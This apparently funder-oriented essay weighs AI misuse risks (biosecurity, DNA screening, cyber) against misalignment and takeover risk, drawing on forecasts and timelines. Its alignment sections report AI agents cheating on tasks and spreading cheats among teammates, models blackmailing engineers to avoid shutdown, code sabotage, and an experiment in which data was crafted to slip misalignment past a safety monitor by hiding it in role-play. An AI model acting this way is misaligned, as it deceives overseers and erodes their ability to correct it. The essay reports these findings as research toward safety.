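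Software patches are much faster to copy. Once a company has repaired a flaw, every customer can install the same repair, although a water utility may have to wait until it can safely shut down its control system. AI also helps defenders find flaws. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) tells developers to consider the benefits to defenders when they assess a model, because many cyber capabilities help both attackers and defenders. Restricting such a model could therefore leave some systems less secure.

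### What specialists expect safeguards to achieve

The best estimate of how much these measures would reduce biological risk comes from a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median specialist in the study thought that AI able to match top virologists at troubleshooting would raise the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. Most of the 46 specialists had doctorates, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. A separate group of 22 superforecasters gave similar answers.

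The institute also asked participants to imagine that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The median specialist then put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if the leading models had closed weights (meaning that outsiders could not download them), companies protected the models against attempts to get round their safeguards, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

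On those medians, the measures remove about two-thirds of the yearly risk and nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. Each such epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, so a fall from 1.25% to 0.4% prevents at least 850 deaths a year in expectation. US agencies value each prevented death at $10 million, which makes the reduction worth $8.5 billion a year, without counting any effect on humanity's long-term future. If the forecasts were right and AI had become that helpful, a programme that cost $1 billion a year would be an excellent purchase.

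However, the estimate is for a complete package, much of which is law, so the foundation can't tell from it what its $10 million would add. Suppliers might adopt screening software that the foundation paid for, or they might ignore it until Congress acted. If the law was about to pass anyway, the grant might only bring screening forward by a few months.

A later experiment suggests that specialists overestimated how much AI helped beginners. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a trial by Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI's usefulness in biology. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the AI models available in summer 2025. It had removed the biosecurity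 safeguards from some of the models.

In the internet-only group, 6.6% of the novices (about five people) completed all three of the most important tasks, compared with 5.2% (about four) of those who also had AI. With so few people succeeding, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the results were far from the median forecasts of a 77-person panel, which were 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, with median predictions of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%.

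After learning the results, 26 forecasters lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also thought the risk would only roughly double if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, presumably because laboratory skill is one of several things an attacker needs.

This result reduces the value of model safeguards, since they cannot remove a risk that the models don't add. OpenAI's o3 had matched top virologists on the written troubleshooting test in April 2025, the achievement that specialists had associated with a fivefold rise in risk. Yet novices with models from that summer did no better in the lab. Someone who relied on the written test would probably have overestimated the danger from novices. The trial provides less evidence about trained biologists, who might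 know how to use the advice, or about the much stronger models of late 2026. A new trial would be cheap compared with the budgets that depend on the answer.

The outbreak forecasts also include laboratory accidents, which screening and refusals are less suited to preventing. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues for more work on accidents, because AI will probably lead more people to attempt ambitious experiments. It proposes, for example, requiring people to show evidence of safe laboratory practice before they can use the riskiest biological models. That would reduce accidents and might expose some people planning misuse.

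### Screening for AI-designed proteins

DNA screening is easier to test than most defences, because a supplier can run known examples through its software and count how many it flags. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes such a test on proteins that AI had redesigned from dangerous ones. In the test, the screening tools then in use could not reliably detect the redesigned versions. One tool flagged only about 23% of them, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

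Most vendors then updated their software, and eWeek reports that average detection was 72% after the updates. The companion report, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, gives an average of 97% for the designs most likely to work, according to computer analysis. The 97% figure is more relevant to safety because a design that doesn't work is harmless even if the software misses it.

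This is an example of a tractable problem, because researchers found a weakness, a small group of organisations repaired most of it, and the improvement was measurable. But 97% detection does not mean the risk of an attack fell by 97%. Natalio Krasnogor, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes*, notes that turning an AI-generated sequence into a useful amount of working toxin still takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Some of the missed designs may never have been dangerous, so the original gap may have mattered less than the detection rates suggest.

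The remaining gap in screening may matter more than it seems, because some suppliers don't screen at all. If the suppliers that do screen handle 80% of orders (an invented figure) and catch 97% of dangerous ones, they would stop about 78% of attackers who chose a supplier at random, but none who deliberately looked for one that didn't screen. Getting the last few suppliers to screen could therefore prevent more attacks than improving the software of all the others.

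### Open models, states and attackers who adapt

Most model safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. If the weights are open, anyone can download and run the model, and the developer can't monitor requests or close an account. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing. Removing dangerous material before training is more durable because the model never learns it, but someone who has the material could still train the model on it.

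The effect of safeguards on closed models therefore depends on how soon an open model can do the same things. If an equally useful open model appears a year later, refusals and monitoring will have reduced risk for a year. That year may be valuable if other people use it to install air filters and close gaps in screening. The institute assumed that leading models would stay closed when it estimated that risk would fall from 1.25% to 0.4%, so the estimate doesn't apply if they don't.

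A determined state can avoid many of the same defences. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons while expanding its own programme, which ran for another two decades. Scharfman and Strahle write that the programme employed tens of thousands of scientists, prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons, and stockpiled vaccines for the Soviet population. A government with a programme that large doesn't need a chatbot's help with microbiology, and it can make its own DNA. The treaty's support unit has four staff and $2.2 million a year, so extra money could greatly enlarge it, but it has no power to make governments comply.

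Protective equipment and detection would still help against a state. The threat of retaliation might help too, since a government has territory and leaders that others can attack. A small group that wants everybody dead is harder to deter, but it has far fewer resources. A budget aimed only at amateurs would therefore leave out some of the people best able to cause an enormous disaster.

Attackers of any size can change their plans after a defence appears. A person looking for DNA or a software flaw will look for the weakest defence. If two routes to a successful attack are equally easy, closing one may barely reduce the risk until somebody closes the other. Work to prevent misuse therefore has some of the increasing returns that people more often associate with alignment. A funder who multiplies the effects of several defences, as if each stopped a random share of attackers, may overestimate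 their combined protection, because the people who can get past one are more likely to get past the next.

### What progress on alignment would mean

In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) bases the most dangerous version of the alignment problem on two claims. Superintelligent AI agents might become able to disempower everyone permanently, and they might be motivated to do so. If there is a 50% chance that they become able to do it and a 20% chance that they would then do it, the chance of takeover is 10%. Alignment research that halves the 20% also halves the chance of takeover. Other technical work tries to limit what the systems can do or to detect a takeover attempt in time to stop it.

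Nobody can measure the 20% directly, because no AI system yet has the option. Researchers instead measure how often existing systems deceive people, flatter them, help with harmful requests or cheat on tasks. Gray Swan's cheating test gives AI agents ordinary work in 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which they cheat. The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports some of the results in the table, and the rest come from Gray Swan's pages.

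| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, which suggests that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour. Such a large difference would be hard to explain if cheating were an unavoidable result of greater capability. But the table doesn't include what any company did or how much it spent, so it can't show how much another $10 million would reduce cheating.

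A high cheating rate is also a reason to worry about more serious behaviour. The report behind Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, treats cheating on low-stakes work as a warning about higher-stakes settings. InternetUA also mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A low cheating rate is much weaker evidence of safety, because a model that doesn't cheat on a spreadsheet might still do something dangerous if it had far more to gain.

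The rate can also change greatly with the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the shared record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of teammates who saw it cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% did. The effect persisted when agents moved to a new task with an empty record, where 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. A developer that tested its agents only one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often they would cheat in a team.

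Tests can miss cheating as well. The UK AI Security Institute uses another AI model to search an agent's reasoning and actions for broken rules. It checks that monitor against examples people found by hand, but still treats its published rates of attempted cheating as lower bounds.

Training data that looks harmless can still produce a harmful model. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude to write data that would make a small research model misaligned while passing a safety monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

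The experiment was deliberately one-sided. The monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences, the company never deployed the resulting models, and ordinary training data doesn't come from somebody trying to defeat a particular monitor. The experiment still shows that passing a screen is weak evidence of safety when something has been searching for ways past it. The result suggests that the problem is unsolved, but the examples could help Anthropic build a better monitor.

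### How fast measurable problems are shrinking

Automated research provides the strongest evidence that alignment work can be productive. In August 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude looked for ways to correct ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and flattery. It read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. The experimenters measured the share of the "safety gap" that each method closed. If a model scores 60 out of 100 before training and 90 afterwards, the method has closed 30 of the 40 missing points, or 75% of the gap.

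Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception it averaged 85%, while six experienced human researchers averaged 20%. The comparison was unfair to the humans because they could not test and revise their proposals. The best methods also improved scores on tests that Claude had not seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones it had trained.

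Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, while the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full training closed 72%. The winning method used little more than 2,000 training examples. This is the most encouraging result for a funder because it suggests that money for computing power could replace some of the scarce researchers, and that a weaker system can help improve a stronger one.

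*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) covers only failures that public tests could already measure. This made the automated research possible to check, but it left out failures that are rare or that nobody has thought to test. Anthropic also didn't find out whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A monitor found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work, or 2.4%. A human can discard a false result when a reliable test exposes it, but would have much more trouble checking a new theory of how to align superintelligence.

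New failures also keep appearing. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits 2025 experiments in which models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Two months later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four other failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud. Newer agents do more kinds of tasks and researchers look harder for failures, so these findings don't mean that earlier work failed. But a funder who sees one score improve can't assume that total misalignment has fallen by the same proportion.

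### Whether success would carry over

The main argument that alignment is less tractable than misuse is that an alignment method has to work the first time it is used on a system able to take over, in conditions that researchers could not fully reproduce beforehand. Engineers normally learn from failure, as when investigators examine the wreckage of a plane and correct the fault in later aircraft. But if a misaligned system took over permanently, researchers would have no chance to correct the method.

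Good behaviour in weaker systems may not show how more capable ones would act, because the weaker systems have had no real chance to take over. A system with bad goals might also behave well until it had that chance, if it understood that it was being tested. Training against visible misbehaviour could then improve its test scores without making it any safer. If so, most of today's measurable progress would have little effect on the chance of takeover.

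Supporters of alignment funding reply that few people work on the problem, so promising ideas may still be untested. Under the logarithmic rule, an extra researcher adds more to a small field than to a large one. This argument was stronger when donors gave $9 million a year to AI safety. They now expect to give about $1.8 billion, some of it for other problems. The argument may still hold for neglected questions within the field, such as how to check work that humans don't understand.

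They can also answer that AI will speed up the research. Claude's 60 hours on Opus 4.8 show that this has begun for problems with good tests. If it extends to harder problems, a field that looks slow today could progress quickly when it needs to. The danger is that researchers would have to trust AI systems most on the work that is hardest to check. Money spent now on better tests could therefore make all later automated research more valuable.

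Another reply is that one solution can protect everyone. A hospital has to buy a separate respirator for each person. A reliable training method takes resources to discover, but a company can then use it on every later model, and its effects carry over to every copy of those models. If the method needs only a few thousand examples, other companies could adopt it at very little cost. But copying would also spread any flaw that nobody noticed.

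The claim that there is no second attempt may be too strong, because people could learn from an early, partial loss of control. If research worked on successively more capable models, that would also be some reason to expect it to work on the next. The result for models up to 4.7 times larger is a small example, but none of the models involved could have taken over, so it did not test whether the research would work on one that could.

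A funder can express this doubt as a probability that alignment progress carries over to superintelligence. Suppose the two fields are equally neglected, and the same percentage increase in spending would remove the same share of the pandemic risk as of measurable misalignment. If takeover has twenty times the expected loss of the pandemic, alignment is the better use of money when that probability is above one in twenty. Someone who thinks the permanence of takeover makes its loss far greater than this could accept a much lower probability.

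The present evidence doesn't justify a precise figure for that chance. Some methods plainly change how models behave, and some of those changes persist in larger models. This is evidence against the claim that nobody knows how to make any progress on alignment, but weaker evidence against the claim that superintelligence will be different. Experts in the Delphi study expected cost-effective measures to remove nearly half of both risks, but they were considering a five-year period and had no superintelligence to test.

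### Feedback and cooperation

People working to prevent misuse can learn from real opponents. David Stiefel writes in NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that Anthropic has detected attempted misuse, including biological research with possible harmful uses, and used the cases to improve its safeguards. Security companies likewise see thousands of ordinary break-ins for every attack on a power grid. Alignment researchers can learn from agents that cheat or escape a test environment, but they have no example of a superintelligence trying to take over.

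Catastrophes are too rare for either field to judge its success by counting them. If the chance of a large human-caused epidemic is 0.3% a year, one happens on average every 333 years, so twenty years without one would be almost no evidence that a screening programme had halved the risk. Both fields therefore have to rely on indirect measures, such as the share of dangerous orders that software flags or the share of runs in which an agent cheats.

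The misuse measures are usually closer to the event that funders want to prevent. If a supplier refuses a dangerous DNA order, the attacker can't use that DNA, although they may try elsewhere. An agent that stops cheating on routine work has become safer for that work, but whether it has also become less likely to take over is a further guess. Misuse research still has many measurement problems. GovAI says there is no agreed way to evaluate safeguards against biological misuse, so two companies can both report strong protection after running quite different tests.

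Alignment research has the advantage of faster tests. Claude could try more than 50 methods on Opus 4.8 in 60 hours, while Active Site's novices needed eight weeks to produce one set of results. Fast tests let a field discard bad ideas with little effort, but they can also draw its money towards problems that have a score, even when unscored problems pose the largest risk.

Both kinds of work depend on other people using the results. Suppose two companies each build a system capable of takeover, with a 1% chance of disaster from the careful company and 30% from the careless one. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 31%. Making the careful company's system perfectly safe lowers this by less than one percentage point, while halving the careless company's risk lowers it by almost 15. A better alignment method would do much more good at the careless company,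 but only if that company adopted it.

The same is true of model safeguards and DNA screening, where the least careful developer or supplier can leave a route open for any attacker. Measures that protect potential victims need less agreement. For example, a city can clean the air in its schools and hospitals without waiting for an AI company in another country to change how it trains its models.

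## Which risk arrives first and why the order matters

A defence has to be ready before the danger it is meant for, so a funder also needs to know roughly when each risk will arrive. The usual view is that people will be able to cause a catastrophe with AI some time before any AI system could take over.

Misuse is likely to come first because it requires less of the AI. Someone who wants to release a plague already has a motive, can do the physical work and perhaps has a laboratory, so they may lack only one piece of expertise. An AI system that tried to take over would need many abilities at once, and would have to keep control while people tried to get it back. A system with those abilities could presumably design a plague too, but one that can design a plague might lack others, such as the ability to run even a small company.

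People will also try to do harm with each new model as soon as they can get it. Somebody will probably tell each model to destroy humanity, and a model with those instructions might do serious damage well before a model with ordinary instructions would attempt any. Critics reply that a model able to carry out such an order would be very close to one that could take over on its own, so stopping it would gain little time.

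### Evidence from 2026

The evidence that AI already helps attackers is stronger for computers than for biology. In May 2026 Google traced the discovery of a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the program's makers, to AI. According to X-Risk Daily, a news digest, a well-known cybercrime group planned to exploit the flaw on a large scale, but Google's warning to the software's maker probably disrupted the plan. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, thought AI had probably found many more such flaws that nobody had traced to it.

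Ordinary cybercrime is growing quickly too. Losses reported to the FBI roughly doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey, the median expert expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Many respondents thought AI-enabled deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, would drive the increase. Cybercrime on that scale would be very expensive but far from catastrophic.

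The evidence in biology is more mixed, since AI matched top virologists on a written test but did not measurably help the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial.

### When superintelligence might arrive

The shortest timelines among the prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a great deal. At that point, an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Even this second milestone falls slightly short of superintelligence, which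 has to be *far* better than the best humans.

Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR thinks Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Most of their simple extrapolations now predict a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. They warn that they published in a hurry, and they could not establish why their earlier model had been wrong.

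The same group's forecasts had already moved several times that year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts hardly changed in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, then changed a lot in November. A funder should take the latest dates seriously without assuming that they will stay the same.

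Two founders of Google DeepMind also expect powerful AI soon, although their forecasts are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence. Demis Hassabis said in October that AGI was two to three years away (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He uses the term to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. In November, Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI", a system that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can, before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*).

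Other forecasters expect AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel in April and May when most panelists would agree that AGI existed. To qualify, an AI had to outperform nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster said 2047.

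The panel's dates are probably too late. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it too. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and things they predicted within six months tended to take between six and 18. Stretching Hassabis's forecast in the same proportion would put AGI between two and nine years away.

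The philosopher Toby Ord argues against choosing any of these dates. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he forecast when AI would be doubling the speed of scientific progress and be able to take over the world if it were misaligned. His median year was 2038, but his 80% range ran from three years away to a hundred. He pointed out that even Kokotajlo, known for short timelines, had a range at the time from 2027 to beyond 2050. In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord still thought transformative AI was probably a decade away.

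### How short timelines shrink the gap

Dangerous misuse can become possible years before anyone carries it out. The table shows the chance that a human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 people before each AI milestone, counting from the start of 2027. One column assumes the 0.2% yearly risk that forecasters gave after the novice trial, and the other assumes the 1.5% that specialists had earlier associated with AI as good as top virologists.

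| Milestone | Date used | Epidemic first, at 0.2% a year | Epidemic first, at 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | End of 2027 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| AGI (Hassabis) | End of 2029 | 0.6% | 4.4% |
| AI capable of takeover (Ord's median) | End of 2038 | 2.4% | 17% |
| AGI (the expert panel's median) | End of 2050 | 4.7% | 30% |

In every row, the milestone probably arrives before the epidemic. Cyberattacks may well do serious harm sooner, and Hassabis has warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raise their standards. But if the shorter forecasts are right, a funder may not have time to deal with misuse first and then turn to misalignment.

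### Whether to deal with the earlier risk first

Even if misuse comes first, that is a weaker reason than it seems to fund its prevention first. The argument is that alignment research is useless if humanity doesn't survive long enough to need it. Suppose misuse has a 0.1% chance each year of wiping out humanity, and superintelligence is five years away. The chance of surviving until then is 0.999⁵, or 99.5%. The risk of earlier extinction therefore reduces the expected value of alignment research by only 0.5%, which gives a funder hardly any reason to move money away from it.

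A yearly risk of 0.1% is also high compared with the forecasts. The biology specialists in the 2022 tournament gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100, or about 0.013% a year, and the superforecasters' estimate was a hundred times lower. The survival discount would halve the value of alignment work over five years only if misuse had about a 13% chance of causing extinction each year.

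Some people who favour putting misuse first have argued that a 15% estimate of existential risk from misalignment should be below 5%, because the estimate assumes humanity survives the misuse of earlier AI. If that were the only reason for the reduction, misuse would need to have nearly a 20% chance of destroying humanity every year for five years. They also count the possibility that a misuse disaster would make governments stop AI research. That is more plausible, but people would still have to decide whether to restart it later.

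More generally, if *m* is the chance that misuse ends everything and *t* is the chance that takeover does so if misuse has not, then:

chance of surviving both = (1 − *m*)(1 − *t*)

The result is the same whichever risk comes first. If *m* is 0.5% and *t* is 10%, halving *m* raises the chance of survival by about 0.2 percentage points, while halving *t* raises it by about five. Halving *t*, the later risk, does 22 times as much good because *t* is larger.

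### How takeover reduces the value of other work

Preventing a plague, in turn, does less for the long-term future if AI systems are likely to take over afterwards. An example from an online debate compares two people who put the chance of takeover at 60% and 1%. Both think the two problems are equally neglected and that a given effort would remove the same share of either.

The first person thinks takeover is 60% likely and the second thinks it is 1% likely, so work against takeover is 60 times as important to the first person as to the second. Other work pays off in the long run only if there is no takeover, which the first person thinks is 40% likely and the second 99% likely, so this work is about 0.4 times as important to the first person. The two people therefore disagree by a factor of about 150 (60 divided by 0.4) on how the two kinds of work compare, and most of that comes from the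 factor of 60.

In this example, the later risk reduces the value of addressing the earlier one by 60%, while the survival discount reduced the value of addressing the later one by only 0.5%.

Even a pessimist who multiplies the long-term benefit of preventing misuse by 0.4 still has good reason to work on it, because people saved from a plague also benefit straight away. If someone saved would live another 40 years without a takeover, and a takeover in five years has a 60% chance of killing everyone, saving that person gains 5 + 0.4 × 35 = 19 years of life on average, about half of the 40 years gained without a takeover.

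One participant in the debate put the chance of AI takeover at about 90% and thought the only way to avoid it was not to build superintelligence. The participant therefore argued that preparing for the other problems superintelligence would bring was pointless. But this argument doesn't apply to the misuse of narrow AI, because a ban on superintelligence would leave today's models in circulation, and people would have more chances to misuse them the longer the ban lasted.

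### Lead times

Timing matters because some work takes longer and some can only be done in sequence. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) gives several reasons for doing work earlier or later.

The main reason to wait is that people see distant risks poorly, which Ord calls nearsightedness. Somebody who spends ten years on an AI safety problem may discover that it was the wrong problem, or that the AI industry was going to solve it anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk could be worth less than a tenth as much if people did it decades early.

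Some work is more valuable when done early. Changing the direction of a field is easier before thousands of people have built careers in it. People who train sooner can use their skills for longer. Recruiting can grow exponentially for a while, and Ord thought that an early hour of movement building might produce a hundred hours of later work. Ord therefore recommended using the first decade mainly to build money, skills and influence, and leaving most of the specific research for later.

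Ord also described "serial depth", the number of steps that must be done in sequence. An alignment project that needs three eight-month experiments, each depending on the last, will take two years even with unlimited money. Ord was least certain about this factor, because the examples he knew from business needed a head start of only a couple of years.

In 2014 a couple of years hardly mattered, because Ord was relying on surveys in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI in 2040 or 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. If Lifland and colleagues are right, two years is now too long for some projects. Nearsightedness has also become less of a problem for alignment, because researchers can now study models that cheat and deceive instead of having to imagine them. Both changes favour doing alignment research now.

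A commenter on Ord's essay gave another reason to start research early: people learn what a problem is by trying to solve it. Active Site's trial showed that this also applies to misuse.

The expected value of a slow project depends on how likely it is to finish too late. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He gave transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within that time, so the book would keep about 80% of its expected value. If somebody put that chance at 80%, the book would keep only 20% of its value for them, and they would do better to write something shorter. Ord recommends giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because people will be less prepared for it and because fewer people work on the problem now than will later. But he thinks people in the field may already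 be giving it too much weight and neglecting projects that take five years or more.

Lead times can reverse the order in which a funder should pay for projects. Suppose the foundation with $10 million will have another $10 million next year, so it can fund both screening and alignment research but has to choose which to fund first. In the invented figures used earlier, screening prevented 0.02 units of harm and alignment research prevented 0.01. Suppose also that the benefit of screening is spread evenly over the next ten years, that the alignment project takes two years, and that superintelligence is two years away.

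cost of starting screening a year late: 0.02 ÷ 10 = 0.002

cost of starting alignment research a year late: 0.01

The foundation should start the alignment research this year, even though screening does twice as much good and protects people from an existing danger. If superintelligence were 15 years away, delaying the alignment research by a year might do almost no harm, and screening should go first.

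### State risks and step risks

The example treats screening as giving some protection every year and alignment as having a deadline. In his book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom made a similar, more general distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, and it adds up for as long as the condition lasts. *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids. Unless somebody can deflect them, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from passing through a transition, and it generally depends on how the transition goes rather than how long it takes.

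Misuse is mostly a state risk, which lasts as long as someone can order dangerous DNA or break into a water system. Each year brings another chance of disaster, so delaying a defence by a year means a year without its protection. The risk from misalignment is mostly a step risk, concentrated at the point when somebody builds a system capable of takeover. If nobody does so before 2030, alignment research finished in 2027 protects people no better than the same research finished in 2029. A funder who knew the date could spend steadily on misuse from now on and time the alignment budget for the years when it would achieve most. Because nobody knows the date, the alignment work has to be ready for an early one.

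The distinction also matters for how fast AI should advance. Postponing superintelligence by a year gives researchers more time to make it safe, but adds a year of state risk. Suppose the chance of takeover is 10% today and falls by a tenth of its current value with every year of preparation. The first year of delay removes one percentage point of takeover risk, the next 0.9 of a point, and so on. If misuse has a 0.1% chance each year of ending everything, each of the first 22 years of delay is worthwhile. If that chance is 1%, even the first year only breaks even. Strong defences against misuse therefore make it safer to wait for alignment.

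Bostrom thought that state risks before advanced AI were low compared with the step risk from AI itself, so he was wary of anything that made AI arrive faster, such as better computer hardware. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on the book, reports that Kenzi Amodei disagreed, citing the "Great Filter", the idea that something must stop nearly all life from spreading across the galaxy, since nobody has seen signs of aliens. AI takeover would be an odd explanation, because the AI systems could spread across the galaxy themselves. If the filter still lies ahead of us, it may be something other than AI, and waiting would be riskier than Bostrom supposed.

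In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Compared with arrival in 2027, the delay would add 13 years of exposure to misuse. If misuse carries a 0.1% existential risk each year, those years add about 1.3 percentage points, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of takeover by more than that. Thirteen years of research and negotiation could easily lower it that much, if countries kept to the agreement.

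The answer changes for someone who cares only about people alive now. About 0.75% of the world's population dies every year, mostly from disease and old age, and a superintelligence might be able to prevent many of those deaths. In the example above, adding that 0.75% to the 0.1% risk from misuse makes only the first two years of delay worthwhile. Bostrom (2026) makes a much more detailed argument of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his models, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's support for faster AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The argument also depends on leaving out future people.

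Neither misuse nor misalignment fits its category exactly. Releasing a dangerous model with open weights is a step, because nobody can recall the copies, and it leaves the world in a more dangerous state. The yearly risk of misuse will also rise as models improve. And if many companies each run systems capable of takeover, misalignment becomes a state risk too, with another chance of disaster every year. In that case, it would be a mistake to budget for alignment as if spending could stop after a single deadline.

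### Early disasters as warnings

An early misuse disaster could also change the chance of takeover. It might frighten governments into controlling advanced AI, or it might damage the institutions needed to control it.

Past disasters have had very different effects on policy. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, and the US government responded by increasing its biodefence spending several times over. Covid-19 killed millions, but the World Health Assembly took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and did so without the United States. The biodefence spending also added a risk, because it greatly increased the number of people with access to dangerous pathogens, and the FBI concluded that the sender of the anthrax letters had worked in the US Army's own biodefence laboratory.

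Judging by one expert panel's forecasts, governments are likely to restrict an AI system before AI causes a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block or limit an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034. The panel's medians imply only about a 31% chance that by 2035 AI will have killed 50 people or done $100 billion of damage in a single event.

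On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after a dispute over a vulnerability. A White House adviser said Anthropic had refused to patch it, but Anthropic's account contradicts this. X-Risk Daily reports that critics complained the government had published no threshold or technical finding and allowed no independent review. The case suggests that a frightened government can act within days. It is much weaker evidence that the government would choose measures that help, and barring foreigners from using a model does not align it.

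A larger disaster would probably be less useful as a warning. Legislators could still hold hearings and hire inspectors after a cyberattack that closed several hospitals, but they might be unable to find inspectors after a plague that killed a tenth of the population. If they suspected another country of causing the disaster, they might also rush to get more powerful AI and drop any rules that slowed them down. A disaster that humans had plainly caused might even strengthen the case for letting machines make more decisions.

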